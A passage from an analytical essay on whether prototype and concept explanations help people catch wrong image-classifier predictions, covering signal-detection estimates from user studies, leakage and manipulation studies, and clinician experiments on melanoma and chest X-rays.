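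Kim and colleagues did not calculate these numbers, but their group averages are enough for an estimate. For ProtoPNet, z(0.732) is 0.62 and z(0.536) is 0.09, which gives a d′ of about 0.53. The same calculation for all four methods gives:

| Explanation | Ability to discriminate (d′) | Willingness to believe (c) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| BagNet | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| GradCAM | 0.15 | −0.52 |
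| ProtoTree | 0.09 | −0.37 |

People were about equally willing to believe predictions from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree's users accepted more wrong predictions and fewer right ones than ProtoPNet's users did, because they could hardly tell which predictions were right.

The calculation also shows that making people more skeptical, for example by warning them not to trust the model too much, would mostly have replaced one kind of mistake with another. If ProtoPNet's users had kept the same d′ but moved their threshold to the midpoint, they would have believed about 40 percent of wrong predictions instead of 54 percent, but only 60 percent of right ones instead of 73 percent. Their overall accuracy would have risen only from 59.8 percent to 60.4 percent.

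These estimates are rough because each participant judged only five right and five wrong predictions, and individual results varied widely. Averaging over people with different thresholds also usually underestimates a typical individual's d′. But d′ would have to be far larger for people to catch errors reliably with these explanations. Even at a d′ of 2, someone with a neutral threshold would believe 16 percent of wrong predictions.

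### How much a convincing explanation should change someone's mind

Half of the predictions in the agreement task were wrong, but ProtoPNet is right about 80 percent of the time on ordinary test photographs. Bayes' rule shows how much a user in that situation would learn from finding an explanation convincing. If people respond to right and wrong predictions as they did in HIVE, the probability that a convincing prediction is right is

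(0.8 × 0.732) / (0.8 × 0.732 + 0.2 × 0.536) ≈ 0.85.

She should have thought the prediction 80 percent likely to be right before looking at the explanation, and should now think it 85 percent likely.

If she finds the explanation unconvincing, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.268) / (0.8 × 0.268 + 0.2 × 0.464) ≈ 0.70.

So a prediction she finds unconvincing is still more likely to be right than wrong. If she can't identify the bird herself, she should accept the prediction whether or not she finds it convincing. The explanation could still help her decide when to ask an expert, since 30 percent of unconvincing predictions are wrong, compared with 15 percent of convincing ones. ProtoTree's explanations are useless even for that, because a prediction is about 81 percent likely to be right if she finds it convincing and 79 percent if she doesn't.

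An explanation justifies rejecting a prediction from a model that is right 80 percent of the time only if people find wrong predictions unconvincing more than four times as often as right ones. With ProtoPNet, the ratio was only 1.7. The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, to more than 19 for a model that is right 95 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that people would react to explanations outside the experiment as they did in it. They might become more willing to believe a model they knew was usually right, which would make a convincing explanation even less informative.

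### Was it confirmation bias?

Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes. Under this explanation, participants start out thinking the model is probably right, then look for similarities between the photograph and the prototypes. They find them easily because two birds usually have something in common.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for why participants believed wrong predictions, but HIVE does not show that it was the cause. Confirmation bias concerns how people process evidence, and the agreement task records only their final judgment. Someone who examined every prototype impartially but could not tell two species apart would also believe many wrong predictions.

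Half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, so someone who expected the model to be right most of the time would also look biased. ProtoPNet's users were not especially trusting by that standard, since they believed 63.4 percent of its predictions overall, less than the 80 percent it normally gets right.

A comparison group without explanations would have helped. Kim and colleagues explain that they compared their results with chance instead because they had hidden the species names, so such a group would have had no relevant information. This is a good reason when the question is whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Someone who sees only a photograph, and isn't told which species the model predicted, has almost no way of knowing whether the model was right and should do no better than chance.

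Comparing the results with 50 percent does not show whether explanations make people more willing to believe predictions. People without relevant information still have to answer, and there is no reason to think that they would say "correct" exactly half the time. HIVE's results are compatible with a baseline either below or above that. If people said "correct" for 45 percent of predictions without relevant information, ProtoPNet's explanations raised belief in wrong predictions by almost nine percentage points. If they said it for 70 percent, the explanations lowered that belief by 16 points.

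Without explanations, people should believe about the same share of right and wrong predictions, except where the photographs themselves contain clues (a blurry one might make an error seem more likely). ProtoPNet's users believed right predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. So even if the explanations made people more trusting, they probably raised belief in right predictions more than in wrong ones.

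Kim and colleagues also ran versions of the heatmap studies in which participants saw three example photographs of the predicted species, still without its name. For birds, the examples lowered belief in wrong predictions from 67.2 to 63.2 percent with GradCAM and from 57.6 to 55.6 percent with BagNet. Belief in right predictions rose by 10.8 points with GradCAM and 8.0 with BagNet. By the same calculation as before, d′ rises from 0.15 to about 0.63 for GradCAM and from 0.50 to 0.84 for BagNet. People seem to have used the examples to check the predictions, rather than becoming more trusting because they saw more supporting material, although they still believed most of the wrong predictions.

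Other experiments on visual explanations have included people who saw no explanation. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users*, showed 150 crowdworkers photographs that a model had misclassified, along with the correct label, and asked them to guess the model's wrong label. People who saw visual explanations were about 10 percent less accurate than people who didn't. This is evidence that explanations can make a model's errors harder to understand. But the participants already knew that every prediction was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure whether explanations lead people to believe wrong predictions.

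### What happened when other teams used the same tasks

Several teams have since borrowed HIVE's design to test their own prototype methods. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, repeated the agreement task with 60 participants per set of photographs, each answering 20 questions. With birds, participants believed 80.7 percent of right predictions and 57.3 percent of wrong ones, close to the ProtoPNet result. With ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, they believed 60.2 percent of right predictions and 44.7 percent of wrong ones. So people sometimes believe fewer than half of the wrong predictions they see, even when the predictions come with prototypes.

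The worst result comes from *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to add prototype explanations to an existing network without changing its predictions. Participants believed 61.1 percent of right predictions about birds and 70.6 percent of wrong ones, so they would have made better decisions by doing the opposite of what the explanations suggested. With ImageNet, they believed a larger share of right predictions (63.7 percent) than wrong ones (55.3 percent), so the reversal may be specific to the birds or to the photographs participants saw. Both teams compared their results with the original HIVE figures for ProtoPNet, which came from different participants on a different platform, so small differences between the methods mean little.

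*This Looks Like Those* (2023) tested ProtoPNet again with a simpler version of the distinction task. About 50 crowdworkers saw explanations for the two species that the model ranked highest and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 51.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A new version of the network illustrated each prototype with several image patches instead of one, and its users were right 62.1 percent of the time. Several patches presumably make it easier to see what the model is matching, for example the color of a throat rather than its shape.

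The ProtoPNet result is hard to reconcile with the 54.5 percent that Kim and colleagues found with four options. The alternatives may have been more difficult, since the second-ranked species is usually the closest competitor, and ten photographs is a small sample. The difference at least suggests that HIVE's most favorable result for prototypes depends on which species people have to compare.

Researchers still use the design. *DisParQ* (2026) reports a study in which 120 participants saw a prototype and chose which of four regions in a new photograph matched it. Participants did better with the paper's new method than with two older ones. But the study counted the region the model had picked as the correct answer, so it measured whether people could follow the model's reasoning, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

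### Objections to the experiments

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 participants per study is a small number. Based on the standard deviations they report, people believed roughly 43 to 64 percent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 53 to 73 percent of ProtoTree's. Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow, because groups of five participants saw the same photographs. Since ProtoPNet's range extends below 50 percent, HIVE can't establish that people believe most of that model's wrong predictions, though even 43 percent is a large share.

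Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, also object that HIVE tested only two prototype methods, on only one set of photographs. They add that it relied on fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what the options mean, as when one person rates as "somewhat similar" what another would rate as "not similar".

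The complaint about ratings is serious for the similarity results, which depend on the exact numbers. It matters less for the agreement task, where the main results depend only on which half of the scale people chose, and it doesn't affect the distinction task at all.

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE hid the strength of each match and marked the matching regions with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the model ignored. This objection is fair, because a low similarity score might warn a user that the model is unsure, and participants never saw one. When Davoodi and colleagues did show the relative strengths, along with a number for each prototype's species, people could work out ProtoPNet's prediction 96 percent of the time, but not whether it was right. HIVE's results apply to a simplified explanation. The full one could be better at revealing errors, but it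 could also be worse, since Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical details because of their pilot studies.

Perhaps crowdworkers didn't try very hard. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations over one's own judgment, with four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three more studies of experts doing such tasks found only weak evidence of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias may come from participants who have no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

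HIVE's participants had little to lose by misjudging a bird, but carelessness alone doesn't explain the results. People who clicked at random would have believed half of the right predictions, not 73 percent, and people who approved everything would have believed all of the wrong ones. Participants also did well when the task gave them useful information, as with the fruit tree. More motivated people would probably have a higher d′, and bird experts might have a much higher one, because they know which details distinguish two species. Kim and colleagues say the ideal test would involve experts or the people who would use the model.

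## Why a wrong prediction can come with a convincing explanation

HIVE measured how often people believe wrong predictions, but it did not measure why the explanations fail to expose them. An explanation can expose an error only if it gives the model's real reasons, those reasons look worse when the prediction is wrong, and the user notices the difference and acts on it. Researchers have found problems with all of these conditions, some in the models, some in what the display leaves out, and some in how people read explanations.

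### Matches for whichever species wins

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes how a part-prototype network explains a prediction by showing the prototypes that provide the most evidence for it. In a trained ProtoPNet, these prototypes mostly belong to the predicted species, because training pushes the weights connecting each prototype to other species toward zero. When the prediction is wrong, the user therefore mostly sees matches for the wrong species.

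Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies only two species and has two prototypes for each. The weight between a prototype and its own species is 1, and all other weights are 0. The table gives invented similarity scores for two photographs, the first of a Savannah sparrow with grass in front of its chest and the second of a Le Conte's sparrow.

| | Photograph of a Savannah sparrow | Photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow |
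|---|---|---|
| Savannah head prototype | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Savannah chest prototype | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Savannah total** | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Le Conte's head prototype | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Le Conte's chest prototype | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Le Conte's total** | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The model outputs "Le Conte's sparrow" for both photographs and is wrong about the first. Both explanations show a head match scoring 2.6 and a chest match scoring 2.1, so a reader can't tell from these scores which prediction is wrong. The strongest match in the first photograph is with a Savannah sparrow's head, but the explanation omits it because it supports the losing species. The gap between the winning and losing species' totals would have been a useful warning, since it is 0.6 for the wrong prediction and 3.4 for the right one.

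ProtoPNet always has a match to display, because it keeps each prototype's best score, however low. It can predict the wrong species only if that species' matches are unusually strong or the right species' matches are unusually weak. The user can't see the right species' weak matches, because the explanation leaves them out, and the wrong species' strong matches look like good evidence.

ProtoPNet shows matches for every prediction by design, so a wrong species comes with matches too. This undermines the premise that wrong predictions come with visibly worse reasons. Participants in HIVE still found ProtoPNet's wrong predictions somewhat less convincing than its right ones, so the display seems to weaken the warning of an error without removing it.

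The number of matches can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* reports that five of the ten prototypes a ProtoPNet learned for the western grebe, a water bird, show its neck. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, several prototypes repeat the neck or the background, sometimes from the same training photograph. A user who sees ten matches might count them as ten reasons, but if another species has a similar neck, half of them could be wrong for the same reason.

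Concept bottleneck models compute the concept values before the label, so the concepts they show are not selected to support it. The six boxes in the sparrow study name the same features whichever species the model predicts. However, all six can be correct when the label is wrong.

### Similarity that people can't see

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the network's measure of similarity matching the user's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether image patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

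For the first direction, they took a photograph in which the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They then altered the color values in parts of the image by at most about 3 percent of their range, which people could not see. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before.

For the second, they trained networks on photographs of 200 species after heavily compressing the photographs of 100 of them, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice. When the networks were later given uncompressed photographs of those 100 species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the birds looked the same. The networks had apparently learned to use the traces of compression. A user could not have learned this from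 the explanation, because it shows which patches match but not which of their properties the network compared.

The compression experiment is more worrying because nobody had to tamper with the test photographs. It challenges the premise that the explanation gives the model's real reasons. The explanation shows the patches the network used, but the user will probably assume that the network compared feathers. Still, both experiments started from photographs that the networks had classified correctly, and neither involved users. They showed that a network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments of similarity, but did not measure how often this makes a wrong prediction look right. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution rather than abandoning prototypes. They think people would easily spot such flaws with birds and are more concerned about medical images. They also found that extra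 training makes the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

According to Davoodi and colleagues, the gap arises because a network learns to tell classes apart, which only requires a photograph to be closer to a prototype of its own class than to those of the other classes. The photograph doesn't have to be close to the prototype in any absolute sense. One network, TesNet, was about 88 percent accurate at classifying seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals with a single prototype for each group, even though the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched.

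The same team measured the gap in unmanipulated networks. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test saw prototypes from six part-prototype networks trained on birds, cars and animals. In one task, they judged whether a prototype highlighted a relevant part of the bird, car or animal. In another, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed similar things.

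| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

People rejected most of the matches from every network, including those with excellent prototypes. ProtoTree's 89.6 percent is compatible with the earlier test, in which people could rarely tell what class its prototypes came from, because a prototype can clearly show a wing without revealing which class the wing belongs to.

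Davoodi and colleagues did not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. They used the first photographs in each class's folder, and nearly all of their networks were at least 70 percent accurate, so most of the matches that people rejected probably came from correct predictions. If so, a poor match is weak evidence of an error. Users who rejected every prediction with poor matches would reject many correct ones, but if they learned to tolerate poor matches, they would lose that warning when a prediction was wrong.

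People reject most matches, yet participants in HIVE believed most predictions. HIVE's rectangles may be part of the reason. Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the area where the match was strongest. In one prototype they show, that area lies in the background, but the prototype's rectangle also includes the foreground. A rectangle like that could make a meaningless match look sensible.

### Birds explained with pictures of cars

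In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how meaningless a network's prototypes could become before its accuracy fell. They trained ProtoViT, a more recent part-prototype network, to recognize the usual 200 bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars and trained it a little more.

The best version of the network identified 85.7 percent of the birds correctly with car prototypes, compared with 87.2 percent with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell more, from 84.5 percent with bird prototypes to 77.8 percent with car prototypes. When one of these networks correctly recognized a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important reason in its explanation was that the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

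The headlight is the network's real reason in the sense that its score enters the calculation, but a person can't assess that reason. So an explanation can show the model's real reasons in a technical sense and still be useless to someone deciding whether to believe a label.

A prototype that shows a headlight would not convince any user. But Baniecki and Biecek also replaced the prototypes with patches from 13 bird species outside the 200, and the networks were still 79.7 to 85.6 percent accurate. Someone who doesn't know birds could easily find those explanations convincing, even though every prototype shows a species that the network can't name. Baniecki and Biecek argue that confirmation bias could keep users from noticing such a manipulation, but they did not test this on people.

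They also manipulated a different network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained it to change its diagnosis when a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to the one for the unmarked image. The mark changed between 82 and 91 percent of diagnoses, depending on the version of the network, and in these cases the explanation did not show that the mark was the reason.

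Both manipulations show that high accuracy is not evidence that a model's prototypes are meaningful. They require someone with control over the model, so they don't show that ordinary training produces meaningless prototypes. The compressed photographs in the earlier experiment are an accidental version of the mark in the corner, because those networks also relied on something the explanation didn't reveal.

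Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate, because developers train them on labeled concepts and users can compare each named concept with the image. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that each concept value represents the concept it is named after.

### Concept values that carry hidden information

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticizes only explanations that researchers add to a finished network. It exempts interpretable models, which it defines as those that provide their own faithful explanations. Concept bottleneck models seem to qualify because the label depends on the photograph only through the concept values, although a value can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem called leakage.

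Leakage is possible because the values passed to the second part of the model are often fractions rather than zeros and ones. Take the invented formula from the first section, in which the score for "Savannah sparrow" is

2 × striped chest + 0.5 × white throat − 1.5 × warm-colored chest − 1.

Suppose most training photographs of Savannah sparrows were taken in dry grassland and most photographs of Le Conte's sparrows were taken in marshes. The model learns to output 0.9 for a striped chest in grassland and 0.6 for an identical chest in a marsh. The display turns a box blue when the value is above 0.5, so the box is blue in both cases.

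For example, two photographs of Savannah sparrows, one in grassland and one in a marsh, might both have a value of 0 for "white throat" and 0.4 for "warm-colored chest". In grassland the score is 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, and the model outputs "Savannah sparrow". In the marsh it is 1.2 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the model outputs "Le Conte's sparrow". The boxes are the same in both cases, and the model correctly detects the stripes in both. A user who checked the stripes against the bird would find nothing wrong, because the marsh caused the error.

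Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that real models contain hidden information of this kind. They used more than 36,000 knee X-rays, from which a model predicts the severity of arthritis through ten clinical features. They trained models with only one of the ten features as a bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle" that received the true value of the same feature. If the bottleneck contained only that feature, the model should do no better than the oracle.

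The result depended on the training method. Training both parts jointly let the concept values adapt to the task of predicting severity. The typical error of a one-feature model was then 0.44 to 0.50 points, depending on the feature, while the oracle's was 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten features had an error of 0.42, so a single number carried almost as much information about severity as all ten together. Most of that information can't have been about the feature the number was named after.

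Training the two parts separately mostly solved the problem. The error was between 0.56 and 0.76 when the second part learned from the first part's predicted values, and between 0.58 and 0.79 when it learned from the true values. The models trained on predicted values still did slightly better than the oracle on nine of the ten features, possibly because a fractional prediction also indicates how clear a feature is, which the true value doesn't.

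This is strong evidence against the premise that the explanation gives the model's real reasons, at least for jointly trained models with too few concepts. Koh and colleagues favor joint training, the method used to train the bird model described earlier. The evidence is weaker for models with a full list of concepts. With all ten features, the joint model was no more accurate than one trained in sequence, so leakage gave it no measurable benefit. The amount of leakage also depends on how heavily training penalizes concept errors. Margeloiu and colleagues did not test users, so it is unclear how often leakage produces a wrong label with every box correct.

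They also looked at which pixels influenced each concept. The value for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and the value for "leg color" did not depend on the leg, even in a model whose parts they had trained separately. But they acknowledge that the heatmaps they used may not suit such models, so the leakage result is more reliable.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models (2025)* points out that an ordinary concept bottleneck model learns to predict each concept from one of its internal values. This ensures that the value contains the concept, but the value can also contain other information, which is called leakage. To discourage leakage, the paper proposes "minimal" models, which also predict the internal value from the concept. Training then penalizes anything in the value that the concept can't account for.

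Concept explanations for already trained networks can also depend on the images used to produce them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that these methods find the relevant concepts by running the network on a second set of images labeled with concepts. With one such set, the explanation for the prediction "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With another, it consisted of a plaything and a road. The network was the same, so at least one of these explanations poorly describes how it made the prediction.

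They also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" named a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door, all of which were harder to recognize than the bathroom. A network that recognizes bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably doesn't rely on bathtubs to recognize bathrooms. In the Caltech-UCSD collection, bird attributes were likewise harder to learn than bird species. In a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict the species from the attributes, this would make leakage more likely during training, because other clues in the photograph predict the species better.

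### What the display leaves out

Even an accurate explanation of the calculation loses information when it is simplified for display. One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' examples explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, with weights such as 4.2 for a bed, 0.8 for a windowpane and −0.1 for a flower. Few people will read a list of 37 concepts and weights, but a display without the weights would hide these differences, as the six sparrow boxes do.

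For some prototype networks, no short list of prototypes can accurately summarize how the network reached its decision. Davoodi and colleagues checked whether each network would reach the same decisions using only its ten most active prototypes, the number that explanations usually show. ProtoPNet often did. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, reached the same decision only 12 percent of the time with ten prototypes, and only 39 percent of the time with 100 of its 202. A user could find all ten displayed matches convincing and still know little about why the network chose that label.

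Users may also fail to recognize the concepts in the image. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 crowdworkers. Participants recognized on average 71.7 percent of the concepts in an image when explanations used 8 concepts, but only 56.8 percent when they used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts per explanation, while existing methods use hundreds or thousands.

This is direct evidence against the premise that users can tell good reasons from bad ones. A user who overlooks a feature in the image can't notice that the model also failed to detect it. If the model correctly reports a feature that the user can't find, the user has to decide whether the model is wrong or they missed it. A beginner might well defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of checking. Results varied widely between people, though, and six features of a sparrow may be easier to find than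 the contents of a cluttered room.

The participants also tried to predict the model's output from its explanations. They were right 64.8 percent of the time when shown 8 concepts and 60.0 percent when shown example images. Given how much individual scores varied, Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage over examples.

### What newer methods test

Many developers have responded to these problems by trying to make the explanations clearer. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make its prototypes instead of taking them from photographs. Each prototype is a picture that strongly activates one feature of an existing classifier. The method is useful when the training data are private, as in hospitals, and it leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

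In the user study, unpaid volunteers rated how similar the prototypes were to the photograph, whether they could see the prototypes' features in it, and how coherent each row of prototypes was. In one comparison task, they had to choose the explanation that fitted the photograph. Some explanations came from the classes that the classifier had responded to most strongly, and others came from random classes. On everyday images, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time with ProDG, 57 percent with EPIC and 59 percent with InfoDisent.

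The participants showed that they could see why the classifier might favor a class, which is useful for understanding it, but none of these tasks asked them to accept or reject a prediction. A high score on the matching task could even be a bad sign, because when the classifier is wrong, it responds most strongly to the wrong class. If that class's prototypes fit the photograph much better than those of a random class, the explanation supports the error.

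DisParQ, the method whose users matched prototypes to regions of a new photograph, has the same limitation. Its users picked the model's region 69 percent of the time, compared with 60 and 53 percent for the two older methods and 25 percent for guessing. They also rated its prototypes as the most consistent, meaning each one more reliably showed the same part of an object. These improvements help people see what a model has matched, and they address some of the complaints about ProtoPNet. But the paper warns that even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

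Clearer prototypes could help users notice bad matches, or they could make every prediction more persuasive. Ratings of similarity and consistency would rise in both cases. Developers would have to show users wrong predictions and measure how often they accept them to tell which effect occurred.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

The cases so far involve users who examine the explanation and are misled by it. Users might instead hardly examine it and treat it as a general sign that the model is competent. Better prototypes or leak-free concepts would not help then, because these users are not responding to what the explanation contains.

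She would have some reason to take this shortcut. Checking ten prototypes or six boxes takes effort, and by the earlier calculation for ProtoPNet, the check would almost never change her decision if she can't identify the bird herself. Some experiments have tried to reduce the effort, but the shortcut will stay attractive as long as checking isn't worth the effort that remains.

The best evidence on this question comes from chest X-rays rather than birds. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant saw 80 images. For each image, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The model was right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw 20 images with only the suggestion,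 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

Kayser and colleagues told participants that they were working with four different models, but all four used the same classifier and were equally accurate. Participants still thought that the model with heatmaps was 17 percent less accurate, on average, than the one with written explanations. The written explanations thus seem to have raised people's opinion of the model.

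The difference doesn't show that every explanation will have this effect. Participants ranked the four models by preference, and the one with heatmaps came last, slightly behind the one with no explanation. If participants took any explanation as a sign of competence, they should have ranked the heatmap model above the one with no explanation. Fluent medical language may suggest expertise in a way that a heatmap does not, and Kayser and colleagues suggest that its confident, human-like tone contributes to overreliance.

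Participants' behavior moved in the same direction as their opinions. They agreed with 67.3 percent of the suggestions that came with written explanations, versus an average of 63.8 percent for the other explanation types. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with the two combined. Laziness doesn't obviously explain this, because participants spent 42.8 seconds on each image with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds without one, and Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth.

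### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can contain correct information even if the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. In one case the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

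Accurate explanations helped people when the model was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Participants who saw a wrong suggestion with a comparatively accurate written explanation were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with it than participants who saw only the suggestion, which is evidence that the explanations themselves caused some of the overreliance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison uses a subset of the cases and is one of many in the paper. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

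The radiologists generally gave much lower ratings to explanations of wrong suggestions, so people in this experiment could have used the quality of an explanation to catch errors. They apparently did when shown heatmaps and text together. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, their accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with no explanation. Written explanations alone produced no such benefit, because people did not use the warning in the text.

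Accurate concept explanations may mislead people in the same way. A wrong label with six correct boxes is like a wrong diagnosis with a correct description of the lung. The user checks the explanation, finds that it is true, and may conclude that the label is true as well. The harm from accurate explanations was stronger for visual explanations than for written ones, which makes it more plausible that it would extend to other formats.

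But the model wrote its explanations after choosing a diagnosis and based them partly on that diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis came with an argument in its favor. A concept bottleneck model computes its concepts first, and a blue box labeled "striped chest" includes no argument that stripes point to one species rather than another. Six boxes also resemble a colleague's advice less than written text does. For these reasons, I expect concept boxes to have a smaller effect, if they have any.

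Prototype explanations are more like the written ones, because the predicted label determines which prototypes appear. Each match may be accurate, in that the two heads do look alike, and still support the wrong species. An experiment to measure the effect on trust would need wrong predictions whose matches or boxes are all accurate, and a group that sees the same predictions without the matches or boxes.

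## Greater confidence without greater accuracy: studies with clinicians

In two experiments, explanations made clinicians more confident in their own judgments without measurably improving those judgments. One used concept explanations of skin lesions, and the other prototype explanations of ultrasound images. This matters because a dermatologist who is unsure about a mole might remove it or ask a colleague, while one who feels sure it is harmless will probably leave it alone.

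In this pattern, people who see a prediction with its explanation are more confident in their decisions than people who see only the prediction, but they are right no more often. A prediction alone often makes people both more confident and more accurate, and a rise in confidence is not a concern when it comes from better decisions.

### When a rise in confidence is a mistake

Suppose clinicians state their confidence as the probability that they are right. A clinician is well calibrated if she is right in 70 percent of the cases in which she is 70 percent sure, and likewise for every other level. Over many cases, her average confidence k then equals her accuracy a. The usual measure of overconfidence is the difference,

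k − a.

If an explanation raises a clinician's average confidence (k) without changing her accuracy (a), the difference k − a rises by the same amount. This is an improvement if she was underconfident before. For example, a clinician who is right 80 percent of the time but only 65 percent sure on average scores −15 points. If an explanation makes her 75 percent sure, her score rises to −5 and her confidence is closer to her accuracy. The same ten-point rise would make a colleague who is right 70 percent of the time and 80 percent sure more overconfident, moving his score from +10 to +20.

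A perfectly calibrated clinician's average confidence equals her accuracy. So if her average confidence rises while her accuracy stays the same, she was underconfident before, is overconfident now, or both.

Averages also don't show which decisions people became more confident about. The table describes a clinician who is right in 75 of 100 cases, first without an explanation and then with each of three imaginary ones. None of the explanations changes her decisions.

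| Explanation | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | 85% | 60% | 78.75% |
| B | 78.75% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| C | 75% | 90% | 78.75% |

Explanation A corrects none of the clinician's mistakes, but it is useful because her doubts now fall mostly on the cases she got wrong, and she would take those to a colleague. Explanation B gives her no information. Explanation C is dangerous because she is now most confident about the cases she got wrong. A study that measured only accuracy and average confidence would give the same result for all three.

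Most studies also measure confidence with a rating rather than a probability. A rating of 7.5 out of 10 does not mean someone expects to be right 75 percent of the time, so ratings can show that confidence rose but not whether it is too high.

### Melanoma concepts shown to 116 clinicians

The larger experiment concerned melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look much like a nevus, or ordinary mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model similar to a concept bottleneck model. It outputs "melanoma" if it detects at least two characteristics that dermatologists use as signs of melanoma, such as "grey patterns". Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images to train it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81 percent.

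Each clinician judged the same 15 images (one of them a repeat) in three rounds:

1. In the first round, the clinicians worked alone. They also chose the characteristics that supported their diagnosis and marked them on the image.
2. In the second round, they saw the model's diagnosis.
3. In the third round, they saw the diagnosis with an explanation. It named the characteristics the model had detected, outlined where they were, and indicated how strong the evidence was.

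At least two weeks passed between rounds, and Chanda and colleagues did not tell the participants that the images were the same. Of the 116 people who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists and 33 were residents. From the second round on, participants knew how often the model recognized melanomas and nevi.

Predictions alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. The table shows what changed when they also saw explanations.

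| Measure | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all predictions | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the prediction (1 to 10) | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

Confidence, trust and overall agreement rose significantly. The changes in accuracy and in agreement with wrong predictions were not significant.

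Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25 percent and trust by 17.52 percent, but the ratings in the table, which combine their averages for two groups of images, rose by only about 3.5 percent each. This is probably because they calculated a percentage change for every image and then averaged the percentages. If a clinician's rating goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, her average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25 percent, because the first rating rose by 100 percent and the second fell by 50 percent. The statistical test also treated 1,714 ratings from 116 people as separate observations, so the gains are less certain than the published intervals suggest.

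The gain in accuracy was not significant, but the reported difference and p-value are consistent with an effect anywhere from a loss of about one percentage point in balanced accuracy to a gain of nearly three. Individually, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

### Did the clinicians accept more wrong predictions?

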